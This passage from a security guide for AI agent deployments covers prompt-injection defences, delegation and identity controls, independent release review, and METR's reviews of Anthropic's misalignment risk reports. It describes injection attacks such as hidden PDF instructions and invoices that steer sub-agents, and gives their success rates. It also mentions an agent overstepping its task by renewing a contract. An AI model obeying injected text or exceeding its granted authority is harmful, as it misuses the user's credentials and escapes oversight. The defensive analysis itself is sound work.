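Suppose the summary draws on the supplier's document, with label 3 and weight 0.8, and on a note from the user, with label 0 and weight 0.6. If the threshold is 0.3, both sources count and the summary gets label 3. The agent can still use the summary to answer questions, but the gate will stop the agent from using it as a reason to send an email.

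The simplest way to set the weights is to give every entry in the context a weight of 1. This misses nothing that was in the context, but it also marks entries that the outside text barely influenced. A second model can estimate the influence instead, but its errors can be dangerous. If it gives the supplier's document a weight of 0.2, the document falls below the threshold and the summary gets label 0. Any entry with no earlier entry above the threshold counts as trusted.

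Long chains of summaries make such errors more likely. If the estimated weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewriting, it reaches about 0.22 at the fifth. This is below a threshold of 0.3, so a system using that threshold loses track of the outside source. Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter setting that refuses sensitive actions based on entries without a recorded source. In their analysis, it also blocked one of four legitimate workflows, in which the agent acted on an instruction that the user had saved directly.

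The first tests used three scripted attacks. Signatures alone stopped one, and the full system stopped all three. Because a script replaced the model, these results confirm that the rules work as designed but don't estimate success rates in use. The tests with live models were small. With GPT-5.3-Codex, an agent without the defence made the sensitive call in 5 of 20 trials. A defended agent never did, though that result is consistent with a true rate of up to 16%.

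Another test used six AgentDojo banking cases and an agent set up to trust tool output. Attacks succeeded in all six cases without the defence and in none with it. When the defence refused the bad calls, the agent completed only two of the six legitimate tasks, the same number as without a defence. When the defence instead replaced the attacker's values with values from a trusted bill, the agent completed four. Those trusted values came from the benchmark's answers, so a company would first have to label its own reliable sources.

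Signing and checking add little delay, about 0.2 milliseconds to write an entry and 0.7 to check eight retrieved ones. If a model estimates the weights, every write also needs an extra model call. Deletion adds a marker to the log and keeps the original entry's fingerprint, which prevents anyone from hiding a deletion. The reviewer still has to check that the deleted text is gone from the store and its backups.

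### How AgentSys keeps tool output out of the main context

MemLineage deals with hostile text after it has entered memory. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, February 2026) reduces how much of it reaches the main agent's context, which is a kind of working memory. Hostile text does more damage the longer it stays there. With no defense in place, attacks on AgentDojo tasks with four tool calls succeeded 61% of the time when the text arrived with the first call, 15% with the second and 6% with the third.

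Suppose the main agent needs the email addresses of a user's colleagues from a long web page:

1. Before it sees the page, the main agent declares what it wants back, in this case a list of names and addresses.
2. The tool fetches the page, and the harness gives it to a separate worker agent. The worker sees neither the user's request nor the main agent's history.
3. The worker extracts the names and addresses. If it wants to call another tool that could change or send something, a validator decides whether it may. The validator is a model that sees the user's request and the list of tool calls but never the page.
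4. If the validator refuses, another model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the page, and the worker starts again. The number of attempts is limited.
5. The harness passes the worker's answer to the main agent only if it is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. It then discards the worker's context.

With GPT-4o-mini, this defence reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 0.8%. Without attacks, the agent completed 64.4% of tasks with the defence and 63.5% without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, 4.25% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL allowed no successful attacks in the same AgentDojo comparison but completed only 30% of the tasks, compared with 77% in its developers' own tests. AgentSys gives up CaMeL's firmer guarantee to let the agent decide its next step as it goes.

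Most of the protection comes from using separate workers. With separate workers but neither the validator nor the cleaning step, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time, though the agent completed only 56% of its tasks. With the validator and the cleaning step but no separate workers, attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time. The full system used 3.25 million tokens, about four times the 0.82 million used by an undefended agent, which is a considerable extra cost for a busy product.

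The remaining weak point is the answer the worker sends back. A name field can hold any text, including an instruction. The final check confirms only that the answer is valid JSON, so a worker under an attacker's influence could also add fields nobody asked for. Wen and colleagues tested attacks on this channel. The success rate rose to 1.4% with a handwritten attack and 2.1% with an automated one, which reached 6.9% in the banking tasks. Skilled human attackers might succeed more often. A team could tighten the check by rejecting undeclared fields and limiting each field to the characters and length it needs.

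Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys only within single tasks, so its effect on memory poisoning across sessions is unknown. AgentSys should help if the harness writes memories only from the main agent's context, because that context would contain less outside text. If the harness also saves the workers' transcripts or raw tool results, hostile text can enter memory and return in a later session. A reviewer can check for this by planting a distinctive sentence in a web page the agent reads, then looking for it in the saved memories.

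## Reviewing delegated requests and agent identity

Delegation means passing a task, and some authority to do it, from a person to an agent or from one agent to another. Each system that handles a delegated request may confirm that the agent has permission, even when whoever started the request does not. A reviewer therefore traces each sensitive request back to whoever started it and looks for points where someone gains permissions by going through an agent.

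### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

A confused deputy is a program that mistakenly uses its high privileges for someone who lacks them. The term dates from 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, and the operators had given it permission to write to files there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system opened it and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

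The compiler had its own authority, which it needed to write the statistics, and the user's authority, which was all it should have used to write the debugging output. It had no way to indicate which one a request relied on.

Making the compiler reject certain file names would not have worked well, because some users had good reasons to write to other directories and each new sensitive file would have meant changing the compiler. Tymshare instead let programs choose between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user who can't write to the billing file therefore has no capability for that file to give the compiler.

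Agents have much the same problem. The model receives both the user's request and a stranger's email as text, and the resulting tool call carries the agent's credentials regardless of which one prompted it.

### Whose authority the procurement agent uses

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a confused deputy in a company that lets an agent manage purchases and write to suppliers:

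| Step | Whose authority is in use |
|---|---|
| The company gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment | The company's, which it passes to the agent |
| Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output | The procurement agent's, even if someone else shaped the output |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow | The tool's, which is small |
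| The attacker sends crafted requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments | The agent's, for the attacker's purposes |
| The audit log records the actions under the agent's identity | The log shows the agent's authority and hides the attacker's part |

The logs look legitimate, which delays detection. If each request also named its original source, the finance system could refuse a payment that the source had no right to approve. That would stop a junior employee from using the agent to approve their own purchase, but not an attacker who hijacked a task the finance director had started, because the director's name would pass the check.

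### When an agent has access but no authority

An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. The invoice agent does this when it tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. OpenAI argues that the renewal is outside the agent's task, even if the payment is within its limits, because signing a contract has legal consequences.

Checking the requester's permissions might not catch this. The clerk who started the invoice run may have permission to pay that supplier but not to sign a new contract. The payment system also needs a record of which task the payment belongs to and what that task covers. For example, it could require a purchase order that the agent can't create. Routine invoices would go through, while the renewal would have no matching order and would go to a person.

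OpenAI recommends asking for a new grant or a stronger approval when a task reaches such a point, instead of quietly widening the agent's access. The grant should have a time limit. Otherwise an exception for one renewal could become a standing permission to renew anything.

### How authority should pass from one agent to another

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, making it a distinct principal (a party to which a system can grant permissions). The organisation that runs the agents keeps a registry of them and denies access to any agent whose key isn't in it.

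NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post drawing on public comments about agent identity, warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords. The agent then gets all of the person's access, and the logs don't show which of them acted. The same happens when a coding agent runs under a developer's local account. Agents can also ask for passwords while working, through an MCP feature for requesting more information from the user. The MCP specification warns against using that feature for sensitive information, so a reviewer should check whether the harness blocks such requests.

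An agent's name alone isn't enough to identify a task, because the same agent may be working on hundreds of tasks at once. OpenAI combines a record of the agent's software with identifiers for the running copy and the task, and often the client and session. Incident responders can then stop one task without stopping every copy of the agent.

Many systems use an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among others, called sub-agents. The task tokens that OpenAI recommends for tool access can be extended to such a chain:

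1. The user starts a task, and the identity system issues a token that names the user, the orchestrator and the permitted purpose.
2. When the orchestrator delegates part of the job, it exchanges this token for a narrower one. The new token names the sub-agent as the party acting and keeps the user as the original requester.
3. The sub-agent exchanges its token for a short-lived credential for one resource and action.
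4. The resource checks who is acting, for whom and for what purpose before it carries out the request.
5. The identity system records each grant, and the remaining authority expires when the task ends.

A short lifetime doesn't stop someone from using a stolen token before it expires. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol that ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

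The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents must not change their own privileges or start unapproved delegation without an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. They also recommend fresh proof of identity before every privileged call. Expiry limits access that nobody remembers to withdraw, but in an emergency, access has to be revoked. OpenAI says suspending an agent should stop new credentials from being issued, end the affected tasks and sessions, and alert the systems that accepted earlier credentials. Drills for stopping an agent should therefore include one in which a sub-agent is still running.

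A record of each grant matters when something goes wrong. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, several agents work together to approve payments, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused an incorrect payment. A reviewer can pick a completed payment from a test run and ask the team to name the person who started it, the agents that handled it and the permission each one used.

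### A chain in which permissions can only shrink

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives an exact rule for narrowing permissions. A scope has four parts: R is the set of resources, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the combinations of actions that the policy prohibits. When one party delegates to another, software outside the model combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

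S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The recipient keeps only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes. It inherits every prohibition from either one.

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an orchestrator to check and pay this week's invoices, and the orchestrator has a sub-agent query any discrepancies with suppliers. Leaving out the data classes, which narrow in the same way, the scopes might be:

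| Scope | Resources | Actions | Prohibited in one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Invoices, purchase orders, payroll | Read, pay, email outsiders | Nothing |
| Orchestrator's role | Invoices, purchase orders, contracts | Read, pay, email outsiders | Paying and emailing outsiders |
| Orchestrator in this task | Invoices, purchase orders | Read, pay, email outsiders | Paying and emailing outsiders |
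| Sub-agent's role | Invoices, purchase orders, contracts | Read, email outsiders | Nothing |
| Sub-agent in this task | Invoices, purchase orders | Read, email outsiders | Paying and emailing outsiders |

The clerk isn't allowed to read contracts, so neither the orchestrator nor the sub-agent can read them on the clerk's behalf, even though both of their roles cover contracts. If an invoice contains hidden instructions for the sub-agent to send a contract to a stranger, the system blocks access to the contract.

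The prohibition applies to the whole session, so once the orchestrator has paid an invoice, the sub-agent can no longer email anyone outside the company. The orchestrator therefore has to finish its queries first and make payments in a separate session. A policy author might find this rule too inconvenient, but the orchestrator cannot avoid it by delegating.

Numerical limits pass down the chain too. If the task allows two irreversible actions and the orchestrator has taken one, every agent below it can take at most one. Muruaga proves from these rules that the set of resources an agent can affect never grows from one step of the chain to the next. The proof covers a single chain, so if an orchestrator starts several sub-agents at once, the reviewer should check that they share one limit. Otherwise, each of them might take the one remaining action.

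A sub-agent whose role is as broad as the orchestrator's keeps all of the orchestrator's permissions, so the reviewer still has to look for overly broad roles.

Intersecting permissions can also block legitimate work. Tymshare's compiler had to write to a statistics file that its users couldn't access, and under this rule it would have lost that permission whenever a user ran it. A separate service with its own narrow authority could record the statistics instead. The reviewer should ask for a list of such services, because each one could become a confused deputy.

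### Where the standards stand

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving software limited access on someone's behalf. Its token exchange extension can restrict who may act for whom and record a chain of delegation, in which each party's record contains the record of the party before it. Muruaga points out that the extension doesn't compute a narrower scope at each step, limit combinations of actions or take earlier actions into account. A system can therefore support token exchange, keep a complete record of the chain and still pass the user's full authority to the last sub-agent. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the permissions in the tokens at each step.

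NIST describes two other specifications that cover part of the gap. Rich Authorization Requests allow more detailed permissions than ordinary OAuth tokens. Transaction Tokens, still in development, are meant to help narrow authority as people and agents delegate it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on a draft about agents, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) last revised their version in July. An IETF working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, but adoption doesn't make it a standard. The July text (IETF, 2026) applies existing standards to agents and looks for gaps, without defining a new protocol.

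NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. It asked how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie that action back to a person's authorisation. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In November, NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarised the comments and invited more. NIST had not yet published the planned practice guide with example implementations.

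The NIST project initially covers only agents inside an organisation. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. The first version will therefore give little help to a company that needs to identify customers' own agents when they send requests to its support system.

### What Bounded Agents adds and how well it works

Muruaga built a system called the Agentic Principal Chain around the narrowing rule. In its threat model, an attacker can plant text in what an agent reads and fully control one party in the chain, such as a sub-agent, a tool server or the orchestrator. The attacker can also learn from refusals and keep trying for the whole session. Muruaga assumes the attacker can't compromise the software that makes and enforces decisions, forge signatures or work across sessions.

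A gateway outside the model holds a signed record of the task's scope, and every tool call passes through it. The gateway allows a call only if it passes six checks:

1. The agent making the call has a verified identity in the recorded chain.
2. The call fits the agent's narrowed scope and remaining limits, and doesn't complete a prohibited combination.
3. The call belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can replay it from another session.
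4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action and those parameters.
5. The system can write a record of the action to the audit log before the action runs.
6. The action fits the purpose that the user declared at the start.

For the fourth check, the system computes a weighted sum of how irreversible the action is, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data is. Actions that score above a set threshold need approval.

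Suppose that stealing data requires both reading a document and emailing an outsider, and that the policy prohibits combining them. The gateway then refuses whichever action comes second, so no sequence of permitted actions can complete the theft. This works only if the policy's author has identified a pair of actions that each harmful outcome requires, and if the gateway checks simultaneous requests one at a time.

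To test the gateway without depending on the model's resistance, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo runs. Two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and ASB, supplied fixed attack cases:

| Test | Attacks that worked without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, data or money sent out | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
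| AgentDojo, manipulation such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB, disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| ASB, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |

The middle column is high because the tests start from a model that already does what the attacker wants. These figures measure how well the gateway contains such a model and give little information about how often attackers would gain control of one.

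The 60.4% reflects a limit of this approach. Most direct harm takes a single action within the agent's permissions, such as a payment to the wrong account, and the system doesn't examine the details of individual calls, so the tools have to check them. Incomplete policies also weaken the protection. When Muruaga removed one prohibited pair from the InjecAgent policy, successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

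Some tasks legitimately need a prohibited pair. If a user asks an agent to read a report and email it to a client, the gateway can lift the prohibition for that session based on the declared purpose. It then relies on its other checks to stop the agent from sending a different document or using the wrong address.

The system also blocks some legitimate work. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the agent's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points with simulated human approvals. The checks take under a millisecond, but real users would need time to respond and might approve actions they shouldn't.

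The evidence about delegation is limited despite the number of test cases. The three public benchmarks mostly involve one agent using tools. The longer chains appear in 99 scripted scenarios with two to eight steps, all of which gave the expected result. Muruaga wrote those scenarios and the 24 adaptive attack variants, so they are better evidence that the software follows its rules than that it would stop a determined outsider. One of the 24 variants succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another. Persistent memory could connect two sessions in this way.

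Progent, an existing system that applies policies to individual tools, also stopped every attack in a matched comparison on the AgentDojo settings available for both systems. Its average task completion rate was 1.6 percentage points higher. A team with a single agent might therefore do just as well with a simpler policy system. There is more reason to track a whole chain when several agents share a job, but public benchmarks barely test that situation.

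### Valid credentials don't show that the user wanted the action

An agent with good identity controls can still take seriously harmful actions that its user didn't request. SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions. In the same session, the agent changes a customer's email address to the attacker's and triggers a password reset. The agent's credentials are narrow and short-lived, and the delegation record is intact, but the user asked only for a summary.

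Kale's first remedy is a signed intent digest. When the user makes a request, software outside the model hashes it, adds the requested operation and the session's identifier, and signs the result. This digest accompanies every tool call. Before changing anything, the tool checks the signature and compares the operation declared in the digest with the one it is about to perform, so a digest for summarising a document can't be used to authorise a password reset.

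This works well for simple requests. But the hash shows only that nobody has altered the request, so the protection depends on how precisely the software turned the user's words into permitted operations. "Sort out my inbox" could cover deleting, forwarding and replying. Even a precise operation can have the wrong details. If a customer asks to change their email address and hostile text supplies a different one, the operation still matches the one the customer requested. To catch this, the hash would also have to cover the new address, taken directly from the customer's message.

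Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against Muruaga's system, 14 used the same type of action as the user's legitimate task, and 12 of those created calendar events. The other four succeeded because the policy lacked a prohibited pair.

Kale's second remedy is to split high-impact actions into a draft and a commit. The agent can prepare a change to an email address, but a separate tool has to confirm it after checking the session and the draft, with human approval if needed. Kale argues that a confused model can't mislead this tool, because the tool checks the session state and not the model's reasoning. That holds only if the state includes something an attacker's text can't produce. If the model can request both the draft and the commit, hostile text might lead it to request both. Requiring the user to confirm through a channel the agent doesn't control prevents this.

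Requiring that confirmation for everything would bring back the problem of people approving without reading. NIST compares it to attacks in which criminals send repeated login prompts until the victim accepts one. It mentions a possible alternative called "flight plans", in which a user approves a set of planned actions together. To keep the work manageable, SC Media suggests that the team start by listing every operation that changes something and asking whether the tool checks that the user requested it, or only that the agent has permission. The team would then add intent checks to the most damaging operations, such as payments, access grants and password resets.

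### When every agent leaves the problem to another

Dividing work into narrow tasks limits what each agent can damage, but it can also leave nobody checking the combined result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model. For the two programming tasks, each team had one manager agent and eight coders.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would alone bring the average cost across all 100 to $1,080.

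With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. Testing a single agent, or a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on a different task.

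Agents in teams tested the complete sepsis program less often than single agents, found fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams after adjustment for the model, but only 4 points higher after further adjustment for testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix.

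That is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a team that happened to be more cautious might both test more and treat more patients. In the recommender task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Another Claude model labelled the behaviour from transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support each label with a quotation.

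A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but neither it nor having agents review one another's work consistently closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were responsible for safety, or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, also wasn't enough on the sepsis task.

Teams did best when they combined two measures. The manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work, and one coder became the safety lead, responsible for the complete system and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back into the range of single agents. It nearly did so on the recommender task too, except for teams running Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead also helped teams running Opus 4.1.

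The results suggest that a reviewer should ask which agent or person tests the combined effect of the delegated work. They don't show that a safety lead would stop a confused deputy, because the researchers tested only Claude models and no attacker was involved.

Giving that job to an agent conflicts with least privilege, because an agent that can change every file is the most useful one for an attacker to mislead. A team could let the lead read files and halt the job, but not edit anything. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test that arrangement. Requiring coders to report to the manager was somewhat similar and didn't work reliably, although none of those coders was specifically assigned to test the whole system. Before relying on a read-only lead, the team should plant a few failures that appear only when the parts run together, and count how many the lead finds and stops.

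## Why the building team should not give the final approval

In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of agents did better when one agent was responsible for the whole system. Organisations need someone in a similar position to decide whether the finished agent, with all its tools and permissions, may go into use. Under self-approval, the builders make that decision alone. Independent reviewers did not build the agent, are not responsible for its delivery date and can block its release.

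The building team still does most of the security work. It knows the design best, so it should write the first threat model, run the first tests and fix what the reviewers find. Only the final approval should come from someone outside the team.

### What builders tend to miss

The people who build an agent share the assumptions that produced its flaws. For example, a team that trusts its own account database will let a support agent read the notes field and, for the same reason, will leave that field out of its attack tests. More testing won't help while nobody on the team considers that a stranger can write in it. Someone new to the system doesn't know who can write to each source, so they have to ask.

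Builders are also responsible for meeting the delivery date. If they find a serious flaw a week before launch, a delay hurts them immediately, while an attack might come much later or never, and might harm customers instead. An engineer can sincerely conclude that an attack is unlikely or that the fix can wait for the next version, and may be right. But the engineer also has a reason to prefer that conclusion, because the alternative means missing the deadline.

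Finally, builders tend to test the intended use. A team that has spent months getting an agent to complete refunds will check that it completes refunds, while an attacker will look for what else it can do. Good teams write abuse cases too, but they think most readily of the attacks they have already designed against.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of an agent's flaws. If their errors are independent, 4% of the flaws (0.2 × 0.2) get past both reviewers. If they miss the same flaws, 20% get past both, because the second reviewer finds nothing new.

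Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share m of the flaws, and r is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is:

m² + r × m(1 − m)

With m at 20% and r at 0.5, the result is 12%. Out of 100 flaws, 4 would remain if the errors were independent, 12 if they were partly shared and 20 if they were identical.

By the same arithmetic, an outside reviewer can be more useful than a second colleague despite knowing less about the system. Suppose the builders miss 20% of flaws and the outsider misses 50%, independently of the builders. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, slightly less than the 12% missed by two colleagues who each miss 20% with a correlation of 0.5. The outsider would have to miss more than 60% before the second colleague became the better choice.

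These numbers are only illustrations, and 4% is optimistic because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. The outsider's errors also stop being independent of the builders' errors if the outsider reads only the builders' threat model. If that document omits the notes field, both reviews will omit it too. An outside reviewer therefore needs to see the running system, including the complete context from a real run and the permissions its credentials actually carry.

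### Which standards require independence

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue comes closest to requiring an independent review. Its full title is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Several of its controls bear on the question, as does the guidance from the Five Eyes agencies:

| Text | What it asks for | Does it require independence before release? |
|---|---|---|
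| NIST AC-5, separation of duties | Different people for duties that the organisation chooses to separate | Only if the organisation puts building and approving on its list |
| NIST CA-2(1), independent assessors | Assessors without a conflict of interest | Yes for the assessment, no for the decision |
| NIST SA-11(3), independent verification | An independent check of the developer's assessment plans and test evidence | Yes for the evidence, no for the decision |
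| NIST CA-6, authorisation | A senior official who authorises the system before it operates | No, but it takes the decision to a senior level |
| Five Eyes guidance | Regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures | No, and it doesn't tie the reviews to a release |

AC-5, NIST's separation-of-duties control, is meant to stop a person acting alone from abusing privileges they legitimately hold. In one of NIST's examples, the staff who administer access controls do not also administer the audit functions. AC-5 does not mention building an agent and approving its release, but it would be natural to separate those duties too.

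Under CA-2(1), assessors may not assess their own work or have any actual or perceived conflict of interest over the system's development, operation or management. They can work for the same organisation. When a small organisation's only available assessors report to the system's owner, NIST accepts a careful check of their results by an independent team of experts.

SPARTA, a space security resource from the Aerospace Corporation, reproduces the text of SA-11(3) in *Developer Testing and Evaluation*. The control also requires the organisation to confirm that the independent party has enough information to do its job, or the authority to get it. SPARTA's version of CA-2(1) is stricter than NIST's and places assessors outside the operational chain of command.

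A control in the catalogue applies only to organisations that adopt it or work under rules that include it. myctrl.tools' *Control Assessments* lists CA-2(1) in the low, moderate and high baselines of FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services for federal use. A company that sells an agent to federal agencies as a cloud service would therefore probably need independent assessors, while one that builds an agent for its own staff might not.

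Even under CA-2(1), the assessors report their findings to an official who may hold the system's budget or be responsible for the business function it supports. That official decides whether to authorise the system, and may want the launch as much as the builders do. NIST's controls therefore make it harder to release an agent without hearing about adverse findings, but they do not give the assessors the power to block the release.

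The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also use the phrase "separation of duties", but they mean giving agents separate roles, such as having one agent read and another act. A team could follow that advice and still approve its own release.

### How strong the evidence is

NIST explains why assessors should be independent but does not measure how much difference independence makes. SPARTA states that independent assessment reduces bias and uncovers blind spots, also without figures. To test this directly, researchers could plant the same flaws in several agents, give builders and outsiders equal time to look for them, and count the flaws each group found.

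The closest evidence for AI systems comes from Nasr and colleagues, who broke most of the published defences that had done well in their developers' own tests. This fits the claim that builders test against the attacks they had in mind. But the outsiders also used stronger methods, so the study doesn't show how much of their success came from independence and how much from effort. Builders who attacked their own defences as hard might have found many of the same weaknesses.

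The rate at which developers dismiss review findings is weak evidence of builders' bias unless we know how many of the findings were real. In *The Agentic SDLC*, an essay published by the US insurer GEICO, Anderson (2026) cites a security vendor's figure that developers dismiss 65% of the issues that AI tools flag in code review, and concludes that a review layer with that dismissal rate no longer works as a control. Yet the same essay cites a study in which only 35.7% of a static analyser's findings were real. If the AI tools were about as accurate, developers who judged every finding correctly would dismiss about 64%.

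The case for independent approval therefore rests mostly on incentives and on how errors combine, with a few telling examples. That is enough to justify modest extra effort for an agent that can move money or change production code, but it is a much weaker reason to put every small tool through a long review.

### What METR found when it reviewed a developer's own assessment

Anthropic publishes reports on the catastrophic risks its models might pose, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), named its authors and its internal reviewers separately and came out alongside an independent review by METR.

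Outside reviewers have not always accepted a developer's safety argument. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

The October review covered a different part of Anthropic's August report, on whether its models might act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

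Both sides concluded that the risk was low, but the difference in their reasons matters. Safeguards that keep the risk low might still work with a more capable model, but if the risk is low because the current model's capability is limited, the next model could be unsafe. Someone who checked only whether the reviewers agreed with the conclusion would have missed this difference.

The terms of the October review limited its independence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a veto can influence what people write even if nobody uses it.

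METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers can at least tell when important evidence is missing.

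Access has since grown further. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. This arrangement helps outsiders learn how the system works, but people who work beside a team every day may gradually come to share its assumptions.

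These reviews differ from a product review. METR assessed claims about a company's models in general, while a product reviewer looks at one agent with particular tools. METR also had no power to stop a release, and its November review appeared almost four months after the date it covered, too late to stop one.

The methods for auditing loss-of-control risk are also less settled than those for product review. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not yet make standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A product reviewer, by contrast, can test a mail server's recipient rule directly and get a clear answer.

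### The case against release gates

A release gate is a point where work stops until someone approves it. The simplest objection to a gate is that it can create a queue. If a security team can review 15 agents a week but receives 20 requests, the backlog grows by five a week. After 12 weeks, 60 agents are waiting, which is four weeks of work, and each team that joins the queue has a reason to call its own agent urgent.

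Some teams will then bypass the approval gate. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, guidance on coding agents from Amazon's cloud business, warns against gates that teams avoid because of the friction. A gate that teams avoid can be worse than a lighter one, because the security team no longer knows the agent exists. Anderson describes a scan of 5,600 publicly deployed applications, built largely by prompting AI, that found over 2,000 vulnerabilities and 400 exposed secrets. Anderson attributes these to nobody having run any security tools on the applications. A stricter final review would not have helped, because the applications never reached one.

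Outside reviewers also lack knowledge that isn't written down. Engineers make assumptions about who may call a function or which data is sensitive, and many of these never appear in the code. A security specialist with two days to learn the system may spend them on questions the team settled months ago and miss the one odd permission that worries everyone on the team. The specialist may also block a safe launch out of caution, since people tend to blame a reviewer more for an incident than for a delay.

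Anderson also argues that release gates are designed for software written at a human pace. A coding agent can revise a codebase hundreds of times a day, so last week's approval may apply to code that no longer exists. One study that Anderson cites found 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds of AI revision without security checks. Anderson would check security while an agent writes code, when the code enters the repository, during the build and in production, and would keep release gates as an audit and a safety net.

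Under this plan, GEICO would replace the manual threat models required before coding starts with automatic threat modelling. It would also replace one-off penetration tests with continuous simulated attacks for the systems those attacks cover. Reviewers would still assess unusual designs and high-risk exceptions.

Much of this is persuasive, especially for changes after release. Some of the numbers call for caution because many come from companies that sell security tools. Anderson's proposed rule of a security check at least every five rounds fits the cited study poorly, since the whole measured increase would already have happened by the fifth round.

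The dispute over who decides is narrower than the essay's title suggests, because Anderson still wants people to authorise production releases, grant exceptions and approve security architecture, even when AI agents have done the preparatory work. Continuous checks are good at detecting when a known rule no longer holds. But whether an agent should be allowed to refund customers without approval depends on how much harm the company is willing to risk, which the checks can't determine.

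Continuous checks can also turn into self-approval. If the building team can edit the rules, lower a threshold or mark a warning as accepted, it is still giving the final approval, in smaller steps. Someone outside the team has to control all three.

### Matching the review to the risk

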